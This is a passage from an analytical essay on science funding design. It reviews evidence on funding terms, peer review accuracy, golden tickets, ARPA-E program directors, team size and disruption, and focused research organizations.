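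The effect is probably real but smaller than the headline figure of 97%. The case for applying it to ordinary scientists is much weaker. Azoulay and colleagues say their results may not generalize beyond exceptional people, and that the quality of HHMI's feedback might fall if the program grew, because giving feedback takes up so much of other leading scientists' time.

The study also cannot show which part of the HHMI package works. HHMI scientists got longer terms, more freedom, more money, better feedback and a famous name together, and talented students may have preferred to join their laboratories. Separate work by Azoulay suggested that the famous name did little to raise citations. But HHMI scientists published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones, so some of the effect may come from the extra money, regardless of the funding terms.

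The length of funding may matter. An earlier version of the study also compared HHMI scientists with 92 holders of the NIH's MERIT awards, which run longer than its ordinary grants. MIT News reported that the HHMI scientists had published two to three times as many highly cited papers as the prize winners. They had about as many papers as the MERIT holders in the most-cited 5%, and 50% more in the top 1%. The gap with the MERIT holders would be smaller if long funding explained much of the HHMI scientists' advantage, but also if the MERIT holders were stronger scientists than the prize winners to begin with.

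The NIH's Pioneer Award offers a similar mix of money and freedom for up to five years. In an evaluation that Nintil describes, experts rated the best papers of 35 winners above those of similar scientists with R01s. But a random set of R01s costing the same usually produced more citations in total. Eighty percent of the applicants who didn't win pursued at least part of their idea anyway, which limits how much of the winners' work can be credited to the award.

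### Renewal and changes of direction

A scientist who is free to change topics may still be less likely to have her grant renewed if she does. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 periods of R01 funding from 1980 to 2015, of which the NIH renewed 45%. After adjusting for the investigator, the institution and the grant, they found that the renewal rate was 6.9 percentage points lower for the tenth of grants whose papers moved furthest from the investigator's earlier topics than for the tenth whose papers moved least. For three other signs of risk, such as having both very successful and very unsuccessful papers, the gaps were 4.0 to 11.1 points.

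Changing direction lowered an investigator's chance of renewal by about as much even when she had told the NIH of the plan in her original application and reviewers had approved it. Reviewers did reward work that used recently introduced combinations of keywords, so they don't seem to dislike all unfamiliar work.

Some penalty might be sensible, since risky projects often fail. Azoulay and Greenblatt think it is too large, because papers from renewed risky grants were cited more in patents than papers from renewed safer ones. If reviewers held risky and safe grants to the same standard, the renewed grants in each group should do about equally well. This evidence is suggestive, but it compares average grants, while the question is about grants that barely won or lost renewal. Scientists who changed direction also published fewer papers in the next period.

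Azoulay and Greenblatt stress that the results are correlations. In a revised summary, they define risk taking as a choice made in advance, but they measure it from papers published afterwards. The data therefore can't distinguish an investigator who changed topic because her first idea failed from one who planned a bold move. Some people may also have let an old grant lapse to apply for a new one on their new topic, though that would usually have reduced their chances of funding. In 2015 the NIH funded about 16% of applications for new R01s and 35% of applications for renewal.

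In a 2023 Brookings paper, Azoulay proposed checking the result against the NIH's own records, which include rejected applications, and running randomized trials of ways to reduce the penalty.

### Gaps, booms and terminations

Losing a renewal also affects everyone the grant pays. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite research by Tham and co-authors (2024) on laboratories that fail to win new funding and may have to close and lay off their staff. A technician who knows how to keep a difficult cell line alive may no longer be available when the next grant arrives six months later. A program with ten laboratories can survive such losses at one of them more easily than a program with only one laboratory.

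Labs that narrowly miss funding may be nearly as good as those that narrowly get it. In 2009, US economic stimulus money let the NIH's heart and lung institute fund 165 grants that its usual cutoff would have rejected. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) describes a study that found no clear difference in citation impact per dollar between these grants and 458 that met the cutoff. That doesn't prove the two groups were equal, but it suggests that a few months of bridge funding is a reasonable bet when a lab narrowly loses its renewal.

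Sudden increases in funding can also cause problems. Suppose a funder supports 100 four-year grants, so that 25 end and 25 start each year. If its budget doubles and then stays flat, it can start 125 grants in the first year but only 25 in each of the next three, because the rest of the money is already committed. Because universities hired more people during the boom, many more applicants then compete for those 25 grants.

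Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, and then let it grow more slowly than costs. The increase was more gradual than in the example because it was spread over five years, but universities had built laboratories and hired staff expecting further growth. Competition for grants became much fiercer. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data, only 36% of R01s that came up for renewal in 2015 were renewed, well below the average for the whole period. Other things also changed over those years, so the fiercer competition can't be attributed entirely to the doubling.

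In 2025 the NIH and the National Science Foundation terminated thousands of grants before their end dates, mostly because the topics did not fit the new administration's priorities. Courts restored some of them. It will be years before anyone can measure what the rest would have produced, and comparing them with surviving grants will be difficult because the two groups cover different topics. But when scoring stability, a funder should give less weight to an initial written commitment if the agency can withdraw it for reasons unrelated to the work. If researchers expect more terminations, Manso's model implies that they will choose projects that produce results quickly.

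### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Super Collider, a particle accelerator in an 87-kilometer underground ring south of Dallas, was the largest US science project that Congress has stopped during construction. Ronald Reagan approved it in 1987, at an estimated cost of about $4.4 billion. By 1991 the estimate was over $8 billion, partly because physicists had to redesign the magnets after concluding that the original ones left too little room for the beam. By 1993 it was around $11 billion.

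Political support shrank as the cost grew. About half the states had offered sites, which gave their representatives a reason to back the project until Texas won in 1988. The government had promised Congress large foreign contributions, but Japan, the main country it hoped would contribute, never committed. Some prominent physicists in other fields testified against the collider because they feared for their own funding. The end of the Cold War weakened the case for an expensive show of American scientific leadership.

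Management problems made the project harder to defend. The physicists, the Department of Energy and the industrial contractors often clashed, and the laboratory was slow to set up a system for tracking spending against its budget. The Clinton administration proposed extending construction by three years, which would have lowered the annual cost but raised the total.

In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted to end the project. The Senate voted to keep it, but in October the House voted again to end it, by roughly two to one, and the Senate gave way. The government had spent about $2 billion and dug more than 20 kilometers of tunnel.

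No test had shown that the collider wouldn't work, but politics wasn't the only reason it was cancelled. The unfinished magnet design had helped cause the cost growth that opponents used against it. The space station had also gone far over budget, but that same June it survived in the House by a single vote. Its contracts were spread across many more states, and foreign partners had already signed up. The comparison suggests that the coalition mattered, though we can't tell how much from two cases.

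A program that needs a new vote every year is fragile even if it is likely to win each one. If it has a 95% chance of winning each of ten independent votes, its chance of winning all ten is only about 60%. Before the program begins, a funder can count the votes it will need and check whether losing a single supporter would end it.

### When to stop

Guaranteed money can also keep a hopeless project alive. Nintil describes a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and co-authors in which the best strategy is the opposite of HHMI's, which is to fund many projects and quickly drop those that don't look promising. But the model treats the list of projects as fixed. If researchers know that the funder will judge them after a year, many won't propose anything that takes five.

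At the other extreme, the NIH's own staff scientists don't have to apply for grants. Critics have said the quality of these scientists' work slowly declined, but blamed the decline on rigid pay and promotion rules, which made it hard to keep the best people. Azoulay and Li knew of no study that compared this arrangement with ordinary grants.

HHMI's compromise is a fixed term, a lenient first review and a tougher second one. The right length for the term depends on how soon the work can produce informative results. If a disease takes four years to develop in an animal, a review after two years will mostly measure the researchers' confidence and presentation skills. But five guaranteed years could let a chemist who can test her idea in a week put off admitting for years that it failed.

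Whether to stop after a failure also depends on what the failure shows about the idea. Broken equipment on a first attempt is a poor reason to stop, but failing a test that the researchers had agreed in advance would disprove their idea is a good one. Continuing to fund the same idea after that only delays the decision. The funder can still keep the people and change the work, as ARIA did when it redirected part of Safeguarded AI. Funders can usually set stricter conditions for engineering delivery, because a component that misses its specification provides clear evidence early.

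A funding agreement can state at the start how long the funding will last, which results would end it sooner, and how much the staff will get to wind down the work.

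## Reviewers, program directors and star scientists

Good funding terms help little if the money goes to the wrong projects. Most public funders choose projects by peer review. A panel of scientists scores the proposals, and the funder supports the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. A few agencies let one program director choose. Both methods assume that someone can predict which projects will succeed.

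### How well review scores predict results

The NIH turns its panels' scores into percentiles. A percentile of 10 means that 10% of applications did at least as well, so lower is better. In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015) compared these percentiles with the results of 6,873 heart and lung grants that the NIH funded from 1980 to 2011. They counted a paper as a success if it had more citations than 90% of similar papers from the same year.

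They measured the scores' accuracy with the "area under the curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen grant that produced such a paper had a better score than a randomly chosen grant that didn't, with ties counting as half. It would be 1 for perfect scores and 0.5 for random ones. For the NIH's scores, it was 0.52. Better-scoring grants produced slightly more of these papers, but they also had bigger budgets, and there was no link between a grant's score and the number of papers it produced per million dollars.

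Danielle Li and Leila Agha's study of 137,215 NIH grants was more favorable to reviewers. After adjusting for the applicant's earlier papers and grants, experience and institution, they found that grants with scores one standard deviation worse, or about ten points, still had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer papers in the most-cited 1% and 14% fewer patents. Reviewers therefore seem to learn something from a proposal that they couldn't get from the applicant's résumé.

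Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed these data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within that group, the scores predicted which grants would get more citations than the median with an area under the curve of 0.54. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations, and 17% of the grants with the best possible score led to no citations.

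The two analyses of these data conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The average grant in Li and Agha's data led to 291 citations, so the 15% drop associated with a ten-point worse score is about 44 citations. That is less than a tenth of the standard deviation, which was 574. Such a small difference can add up to a large gain for an agency that makes thousands of awards a year, but it is almost no help in choosing between two good proposals.

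### Why funded grants mislead

All of these results come from grants that the NIH funded, which makes the scores look less accurate than they are. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) illustrates the problem with an old test for trainee pilots. Among applicants in general, test scores correlated at 0.64 with finishing the training. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. Everyone in that smaller group had done well on the test, so whether they finished depended mostly on things it didn't measure.

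The NIH is similarly selective. Of 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, it funded about 17%, and 97% of the winners had scores of 30 or better. NIH staff chose the few winners with worse scores because they seemed especially promising, so those weren't typical of their range either. Staff also negotiated changes to many projects after the review. If a panel spots a flawed experiment and the applicant drops it, the project may well succeed, and its poor score will then look like the panel's mistake.

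Lindner and Nakamura worked for the NIH office that runs most of these reviews, so they had a reason to defend them. Their statistical point is still correct, but it only weakens the evidence against panels. They admit that nobody has properly tested whether the scores predict success across all applications.

Other evidence suggests that luck matters a lot near the cutoff. Wang's paper on golden tickets describes an Australian analysis, which estimated that 59% of 620 funded grants would sometimes have missed out with different reviewers, and that only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have been funded every time. Discussion may not help much. When two panels scored the same 65 proposals, they agreed no better after discussion than if each had averaged its members' earlier scores.

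Panels can probably recognize a seriously flawed proposal, as even Fang and colleagues accept. They are much worse at ranking the good ones.

### Golden tickets

If averaging reviewers' scores leads a funder to reject some good proposals, the funder could let one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the rest. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has done this since 2017 by giving each reviewer one vote that guarantees a proposal funding. The US National Science Foundation, which calls such a vote a golden ticket, has proposed trials of the idea. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 8, 4 and 3, and another 5, 5 and 5. Both average 5, but only the first has a reviewer who strongly supports it. A golden ticket makes sense if that reviewer has noticed something the others missed.

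Wang tested this assumption on 10,625 papers rejected from 2017 to 2024 by the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores even for papers it rejects. Wang asked which of these papers the conference should have taken if it could have accepted 10% more each year, and compared four ways of choosing them against a lottery. Wang measured success by each paper's citation percentile two years later among submissions from the same year.

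| Rule | Which rejected papers it favors | Gain over a lottery, in percentile points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | Those with the best average score | +6.6 (4.1 to 8.7) |
| Highest score | Those with the best single review | +5.6 (3.6 to 8.5) |
| Score variance | Those that divided reviewers most | +1.9 (−0.3 to 4.3) |
| Minority support | Those with one reviewer far above the rest | −1.1 (−3.6 to 1.0) |

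Minority support is the closest of the four to a golden ticket. It did about as well as the lottery, and ranking by panel mean beat it by 7.75 points (4.35 to 11.09). The highest score did well largely because papers with one very good review tend to have good averages too, and its advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. Wang also matched papers with the same average, year and number of reviewers that differed in whether any reviewer had scored the paper above the conference's estimated bar for acceptance. Across 698 pairs, having such a supporter made a difference of 0.17 points, indistinguishable from zero.

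On this evidence, an agency that can afford a few more awards should fund the next proposals on its existing list. But no reviewer in the study held a real ticket. A reviewer with only one ticket would presumably save it for a proposal she cares about, perhaps for reasons her score doesn't reflect. Wang also couldn't find citation records for about 30% of the rejected papers.

Conference papers are an imperfect substitute for grant proposals because reviewers see a finished result instead of a plan, which ought to make prediction easier. Citations are a bigger problem, because golden tickets are supposed to rescue the occasional breakthrough and average citations reveal little about those. Novel papers also tend to be recognized late, according to research reviewed in *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025), so a two-year count could miss the papers that a champion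 was right about. Wang got a similar result after three years, but that may still be too soon.

### Do panels mark down new ideas?

Several studies suggest that grant reviewers are biased against novel work. Ke and colleagues cite one by Boudreau and co-authors in which more novel proposals got lower ratings, and another in which scientists with a record of novel work did worse in a Swiss funding program. Applicants to the European Research Council who had published risky research were also less likely to win grants. According to a review of 105 studies that Wang mentions, bias against innovative work is the clearest documented effect of grant review. NIH renewal panels also seem to dislike investigators who change direction.

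Reviewers may focus too much on what could go wrong, and they may misjudge ideas far from their own work. But as with renewals, the extra risk may justify some of the penalty, and ratings alone can't show whether the penalty is too large. Li and Agha also found that better scores were associated with more papers in the top 0.1% by citations, so panels do recognize some exceptional work, but their data can't show how much of it panels reject.

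A funder also can't find novel proposals just by looking for those that divide reviewers. Wang cites a study of 49 journals in which reviewers disagreed about as much over conventional papers as over novel ones. This may partly explain why minority support did so badly.

### Program directors at DARPA and ARPA-E

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky technology for the US military, relies on program managers who can ignore outside reviewers altogether. ARPA-E copied the arrangement for energy but still collects reviews of every proposal, which makes it possible to compare the two methods. Using interviews and internal records, Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, describe how it works:

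1. The agency hires a technical expert for three years, outside the normal civil service rules. She has no long career there to protect, so she has less reason to make safe choices.
2. She designs a program around a target. In 2010, for example, ARPA-E asked for electric-car batteries that would cost $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the typical cost was $800 to $1,200.
3. Outside experts score the proposals and comment on them, and the applicants can reply. The program director then recommends which to fund, and the head of the agency almost always agrees.
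4. Each winner negotiates milestones and a budget before the work starts.
5. She follows the projects closely. If one stalls, she can end it quickly, as Physics Today reports.

The battery target specified the goal and left the method to the applicants. A drawback of short terms is that a program can outlast its director, as ARIA's Safeguarded AI already has.

Goldstein and Kearney examined 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015, of which ARPA-E selected 31%. To see what a panel would have chosen, they ranked each program's proposals by average reviewer score and set a cutoff at the number the program had funded. Of 165 completed projects, 55% had ranked below the cutoff. Directors who ignored the scores would have picked about 69% from below it, so ARPA-E's directors gave the reviewers some weight but often overruled them.

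Program directors particularly favored proposals with a champion, a reviewer who scored the proposal highly. When the highest score was one point higher and the lowest was held fixed, the chance of selection was 16 percentage points higher. The lowest score had no detectable effect. Among proposals with the same average score, directors also favored those on which reviewers disagreed more. When Goldstein and Kearney left out proposals with fewer than three reviews, this preference was no longer statistically significant, but the preference for champions became stronger.

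The directors were therefore using scores that did no better than a lottery in Wang's data, but they also read the comments and the applicant's reply, and they often knew which reviewers were harsh or reviewing outside their field. Some told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and considered only the written comments.

Projects that scored below the line did about as well as the others on papers, patent applications and signs of commercial interest. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the sample is small and covers only the first few years, when 8% of projects had achieved all three. It also leaves out the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, which might have done better than the ones that replaced them. Goldstein and Kearney disclose that Kearney works for an investment firm that backs some ARPA-E-funded companies. The study shows that discretion changes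 which projects get money, with no obvious harm to early results.

Li and Agha noticed something similar at the NIH, where panels normally decide. About 1% of the grants in their data had scores worse than 50, presumably because staff had made exceptions for them. These grants received more citations than expected from their scores. Staff probably choose such rare exceptions carefully, so the result may not hold for someone who overrules reviewers half the time.

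### Changing and stopping projects

A director who can correct her mistakes doesn't need to predict as well. In *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), Goldstein and Kearney studied how ARPA-E staff extended, shortened, enlarged, cut or abandoned projects. Staff made such changes often, mostly to timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance.

Most projects did not end early. The 165 projects in Goldstein and Kearney's later data were supposed to last 2.2 years on average but lasted 2.7. Their average budget also rose, from $2.14 million to $2.38 million. The power to stop a project may matter mainly because it makes the milestones credible, though these averages can't show that.

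Projects that staff shortened or cut produced fewer early results than projects that ended up about the same size without cuts. Goldstein and Kearney take this as a sign that active management limits the damage from risky choices. That is probably right, but the projects' loss of money and time could also have caused some of the poor results. To separate the two explanations, an agency would have to leave some struggling projects alone, ideally chosen at random.

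Permission to take risks isn't enough to make staff take them, so a funder who copies another agency's rules may not get the same behavior. The Good Science Project describes a scheme that let National Science Foundation staff fund exploratory work without the usual peer review. They could spend up to 5% of the budget this way but used only about 0.6%, even though an evaluation judged the scheme highly successful. ARPA-E's staff, by contrast, described a culture that pushed directors to take risks, and the National Academies compared the agency's culture to DARPA's when assessing it.

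Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that the model suits "mission-oriented research on nascent S-curves within an inefficient innovation system". An S-curve describes how a technology typically improves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. On a nascent S-curve, the technology is still in the first slow stage, when a few million dollars might show whether the idea works. The innovation system is inefficient if researchers with good ideas of this kind can't find money or the right partners elsewhere.

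The model fits best between open discovery and engineering delivery, where researchers have a plausible mechanism but nobody has made it work well enough to attract a company. Jet engines are a poor fit because manufacturers already pay to improve them. Pure mathematics that serves no particular mission is also a poor fit, because a director would have nothing to judge the milestones against.

### When a star dies

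The best evidence on the influence of individual scientists comes from early deaths, which are close to natural experiments because they are usually unrelated to the state of the scientist's field. Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the collaborators of leading life scientists who died early. The collaborators' publication rates fell by 5 to 8% after the deaths and did not recover.

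Azoulay and Graff Zivin later worked with Christian Fons-Rosen to study how the stars' fields changed after the stars died. Collaborators published less in those fields, as the earlier result would suggest. But scientists who had never worked with the star published more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The three economists think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star while she was alive.

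The two results are consistent because a star can help the people around her and discourage everyone else. For example, if a field produces 100 papers a year, 40 from the star's collaborators and 60 from outsiders, a 25% fall in the collaborators' output and a 25% rise in the outsiders' would bring the total to 105. A study of only the collaborators would show a loss, even though the field had grown and probably become more varied.

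For a program with an agreed design, the effect that matters is the loss to the collaborators. If nobody yet knows which approach will work, a funder who gives all the money to a famous scientist and her former students may never hear about the alternatives. The funder could set aside some money for people outside that circle. However, neither study covered programs with a stated goal, and losing a star may have a different effect from hiring one.

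### What leadership can claim

No study has randomly assigned leaders to large research programs. Agencies tend to give their most promising programs to people they already trust, and good directors may choose problems that are easier to solve. DARPA's best-known managers could therefore have succeeded whether leadership has a large effect or a fairly small one.

An agency could easily test part of this. It could ask a director to mark her favorites among proposals close to the cutoff, then fund half of the whole group by lottery. If her favorites did better than the other winners, she could see something that the scores didn't reflect. Testing her management would be harder, because the agency would have to assign similar projects to different directors at random.

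It would also help to treat leadership as two skills. One is seeing that something might be possible and persuading talented people to work on it. The other is managing the work, which includes deciding what to do next, noticing when a part is late and canceling work that the manager may personally like. The studies of star scientists are about people with the first skill, while ARPA-E's records are mostly about the second.

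The Manhattan Project gave the jobs of scientific vision and management to different people. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist who had never run a large organization, led the laboratory that designed the bomb. Leslie Groves, an army engineer, ran the whole project, including the construction of its enormous factories. The Super Collider had many physicists with a vision but weak management. These are only two cases, and they differed in many other ways, including the wartime urgency of the bomb.

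To score leadership in advance, a funder can look for evidence of both scientific and management skill. For scientific skill, she can ask whether good researchers outside the usual circle find the idea worth their time. A long list of famous papers doesn't show that someone can manage, so for management skill she can check whether one named person has written authority to stop a project and has ever used it.

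## Central mission teams and distributed grants

A person with written authority to stop a project matters most where many people's work depends on hers. In a central mission team, everyone works on part of a single result under one leader. With distributed grants, a funder pays many researchers separately, and each of them chooses a problem. The difference comes down to who makes four decisions:

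| Decision | Central mission team | Distributed grants |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | The funder or leader, once for everyone | Each researcher, in a proposal |
| Dividing the work | The leader, who gives each group a part | Nobody, because researchers pick their own problems |
| Holding the money | The leader, who can move it between groups | Each grant holder, for a fixed term |
| Changing course | The leader, for the whole team | Each researcher, for her own project |

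A DARPA program director falls in between, since she sets the target and can stop projects but leaves the methods to the grant holders.

Central teams are good at making parts fit together. Suppose a satellite's camera turns out two kilograms too heavy. A leader can lower the antenna's weight limit by two kilograms and tell both groups the same day. If the two groups held separate grants, each would have a reason to wait for the other to cut weight. The number of possible conflicts also grows quickly as parts are added, because n parts form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five parts form 10 pairs, and 20 form 190.

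Distributed grants are good at sampling many ideas. If 40 labs try different ideas and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. A team that pursues only its leader's favorite idea would need that idea to have an 87% chance of success to match this. In practice the labs' outcomes aren't independent, because researchers read the same papers and reviewers like similar proposals. A central team can also run rival designs at once if its leader is willing to fund them.

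### Do small teams disrupt more?

Much of the case for spreading money widely rests on research about team size. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The version that *Nature* published in 2019 covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). They scored each work for disruption:

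D = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

For a paper, A is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its references. The score ranges from −1, when later papers always cite the paper alongside the work it built on, to 1, when it has completely replaced that work.

In the 2017 version, disruption, measured in percentile ranks, fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one person to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and adjusted for their content, so adventurous people's preference for working alone doesn't fully explain the pattern.

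The score also depends on how many references a paper lists. Suppose 60 later papers cite the paper but none of its references, 20 cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and 120 cite only its references. Its score is (60 − 20) ÷ 200 = 0.20. If the paper had listed 30 more references, 10 of the 60 papers might also cite one of the additions, and another 300 papers might cite only the additions. The score would then fall to (50 − 30) ÷ 500 = 0.04, although the discovery is the same. Larger teams tend to cite more references, so their papers score lower for a reason that may have nothing to do with disruption.

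Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that the average *Nature* paper had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. They analyzed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and found that the link between team size and disruption was tiny, and became positive at eight or more authors. They also think that percentile ranks made the original effect look bigger than it was. Most papers have nearly the same score, so a very small change in score can move a paper past many others.

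Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years or thirty. They also built a new index that scores a paper against each of its references separately and averages the results. The average rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index distinguished prize-winning and other celebrated papers from ordinary ones much better than the old index did.

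However, the new index may partly measure popularity. For example, two papers might each cite a reference that has 100 citations, with 5% of each paper's own citations coming from papers that also cite the reference. If the first paper has 1,000 citations and the second has 20, the first scores (950 − 50) ÷ 1,050 = 0.86 against that reference and the second scores (19 − 1) ÷ 119 = 0.15. Celebrated papers usually have many citations, and papers by large teams have somewhat more than average, so popularity could explain some of both results.

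Adjusting for references may also remove part of a real effect, a dilemma that *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes. If large teams cite more because they build more on existing work, long reference lists are part of how team size affects disruption, and analysts shouldn't adjust for them. Analysts should adjust for them if the lists have grown for unrelated reasons. The evidence that small teams are more disruptive now looks weak, but the opposite claim isn't well established either.

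Even if small teams are more disruptive, a funder may not get more disruption by paying for them. Wu and colleagues looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 whose authors acknowledged funding from large government agencies. Among these papers, small teams scored no higher on disruption than large ones. Perhaps reviewers prefer safe proposals, applicants expect them to, or small teams feel obliged to stick to the plan that was funded.

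### Large grants and small grants

Funders control the size of a grant more directly than the size of a team. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, studied university researchers in three disciplines with grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. They compared each researcher's funding with four measures over four years: papers, citations, citations to the most-cited paper, and the number of highly cited papers. Researchers with more money did only slightly better, and the gains generally shrank as grants grew, so impact per dollar was lower for people with large grants. Researchers who also had money from the federal health research agency were no more productive than those without it.

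Suppose a researcher with $50,000 writes 10 papers and one with $200,000 writes 20. The larger grant produces more papers per person, but four grants of $50,000 would have produced 40. This assumes the three extra researchers are as good as those who already have grants, which gets less likely as the funder goes further down its list of applicants. The comparison may also make large grants look better than they are if they go to stronger researchers, or worse if they go to people who do expensive work, such as running a ship.

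Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023) used a measure closer to discovery in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*. They examined Japanese grants in life science and medicine since 1991, looking for "emerging keywords", the building blocks of new research topics, in researchers' papers before and after funding. Researchers tended to produce more of these keywords with larger grants. Ohniwa and colleagues rightly treat the return on the funder's investment as a separate question, because a larger grant can help a researcher produce more new topics in total but fewer per yen.

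*Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews earlier work and finds signs that a research group needs about five to eight members to work well, but no conclusive evidence that growing beyond that makes it more productive.

### What counting papers leaves out

All these studies of science measure papers, but a mission team may exist to produce one instrument or dataset. Petersen and colleagues quote a study that put the 2001 paper on the human genome in the bottom 6% for disruption, and Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA in the top 1%. The genome paper had more than 200 authors and cited 452 earlier works, while Watson and Crick cited six. Disruption scores depend on how later papers cite a work, so they don't measure whether the genome project achieved its goal of producing a sequence.

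The number of authors on a paper is also a poor guide to how people organize their work, since twenty professors with separate grants can write a paper together and someone in a tightly managed team can publish alone. Settling the matter would take a study that gives central teams and separately funded researchers similar goals and compares what they deliver. No such study seems to exist, so the evidence on central teams is mostly individual cases.

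The Allen Institute's atlas of the mouse brain is a fairly clear success. The philanthropist Paul Allen put $100 million into the institute in 2003, and a tightly coordinated team mapped where in the brain each gene is active. *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, an essay from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that later federal brain research relied on this work. Separate labs could have produced many of the same measurements, but these would have been hard to combine into one atlas if each lab had prepared the tissue in its own way. The federation campaigns for more teams of this kind, so it has a reason to pick a case that went well.

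### The Human Brain Project

The European Union's Human Brain Project had a central structure but no agreement on its goal. It started in October 2013 and was due to receive up to €1 billion over ten years. Its 112 institutions were to build a computer model of the brain down to individual cells, according to the Science|Business article *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*.

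A three-person executive committee then decided to cut cognitive and systems neuroscience, which study how the brain produces thought and behavior, from the next phase. Critics saw this as turning a multidisciplinary project into a computer science project, according to Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project*. In July 2014, neuroscientists published an open letter that attacked the project's science and management. The signatories threatened not to apply for the project's money unless it changed. Grant's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott Brain Project* reported more than 250 signatures, and the total soon passed 800.

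The Human Brain Project set up a mediation committee of 27 scientists. All but two of them agreed with the critics on almost every point, Scientific American reported. Their report called for new management and a change of scientific focus. The committee wanted the project to bring back cognitive and systems neuroscience, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project*. In February 2015, before the report came out, the board of directors voted to disband the executive committee, and a 22-member governing board took over its decisions.

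A central leader's power to redirect everyone at once is useful if people agree on what they are building. Here the executive committee used that power to settle a dispute about the project's purpose, and many of the scientists the project needed refused to go along. A larger board gives more people a say but can make it harder to drop a partner's favorite work. The project ended in 2023 without a cell-by-cell model of a human brain, though it left a shared platform of brain data and software. The governance dispute probably didn't decide whether the model got built, since nobody knew how to build one.

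### Focused research organizations

A focused research organization is a time-limited non-profit team that builds one dataset, tool or method. The scientists Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed the idea in 2020 for work that is too large and needs too much coordination for a university lab but isn't profitable enough for a company. Under their original plan, each organization would receive five years of funding upfront, then close or turn into something else when the five years ended. Rodriques now treats the five years as a guideline and thinks three or seven is fine if the work needs it.

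The form is a compromise between the two arrangements. Each organization has a chief executive who runs a single team with a single product, but the funder can back many organizations, each with a goal its own founders proposed. If one has chosen the wrong goal, the others can carry on.

Marblestone leads Convergent Research, a non-profit that had launched ten of these organizations in the US by 2026. It has added two in the UK with ARIA's money. Meridial, which has £14 million, is building a microscope system to track connections between neurons in living animals. Echo Labs has £7 million to develop ways of measuring and forecasting the condition of ecosystems.

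In an interview, FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*, Marblestone says the results so far include the largest map of which drugs act on which targets, a 27-fold improvement in the cost-performance of measuring proteins, and mathematical software that several AI companies have built on. The organizations exist to make products like these, but Marblestone runs the program, and his interviewer had championed the idea. He doesn't go through what each of the ten organizations promised or which have fallen short, and there is no comparison with similar projects under ordinary grants. Rodriques himself calls the model "still an experiment".

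In May 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a much bigger trial, X-Labs, which plans to spend up to $1.5 billion over a decade on independent teams. Each team can get up to $1.5 million to plan and then up to $50 million a year, with payments tied to milestones, and it controls its own staff and spending (Smith, 2026, *NSF Unveils $1.5B X-Labs Program to Accelerate Breakthrough Science, Quantum Innovation*). At the maximum rate, $1.5 billion would support only six labs for five years. NSF was still inviting proposals in September 2026, so there are no results yet.

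Supporters of new funding models like to cite Pierre Azoulay's study of HHMI, but Azoulay argued against the plan in *Science*. According to a summary by Pacheco-Torgal (2026), he accepts that grants are bureaucratic and conservative, but he thinks independent institutes would create their own hierarchies and rigid habits. Grants let a scientist change employers or try another funder, and they help pay for training graduate students. That's a good reason not to replace grants with X-Labs, but a weaker objection to an experiment that, by the federation's estimate, takes about 2% of NSF's research budget.

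### Choosing between them

Before committing money, a funder can check how interdependent a program is by asking how many other groups would have to change their work if one group changed its design. If the answer is usually none, a central team adds meetings with little benefit. Someone needs the authority to decide on design changes if they would usually affect several groups, as they probably would in brain emulation, which has to combine recording, mapping and simulation.

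A funder can also ask the people who would do the work to write down, separately, what the finished product is. If their answers match, one leader can hold them to that goal. If they differ, central control will probably turn a scientific disagreement into a fight over management, and it is better to fund several smaller teams with different goals, or ordinary grants, until the field knows more. As a quick check, the funder can use Marblestone's advice that founders should be able to say what they will build, not just which area they will study.

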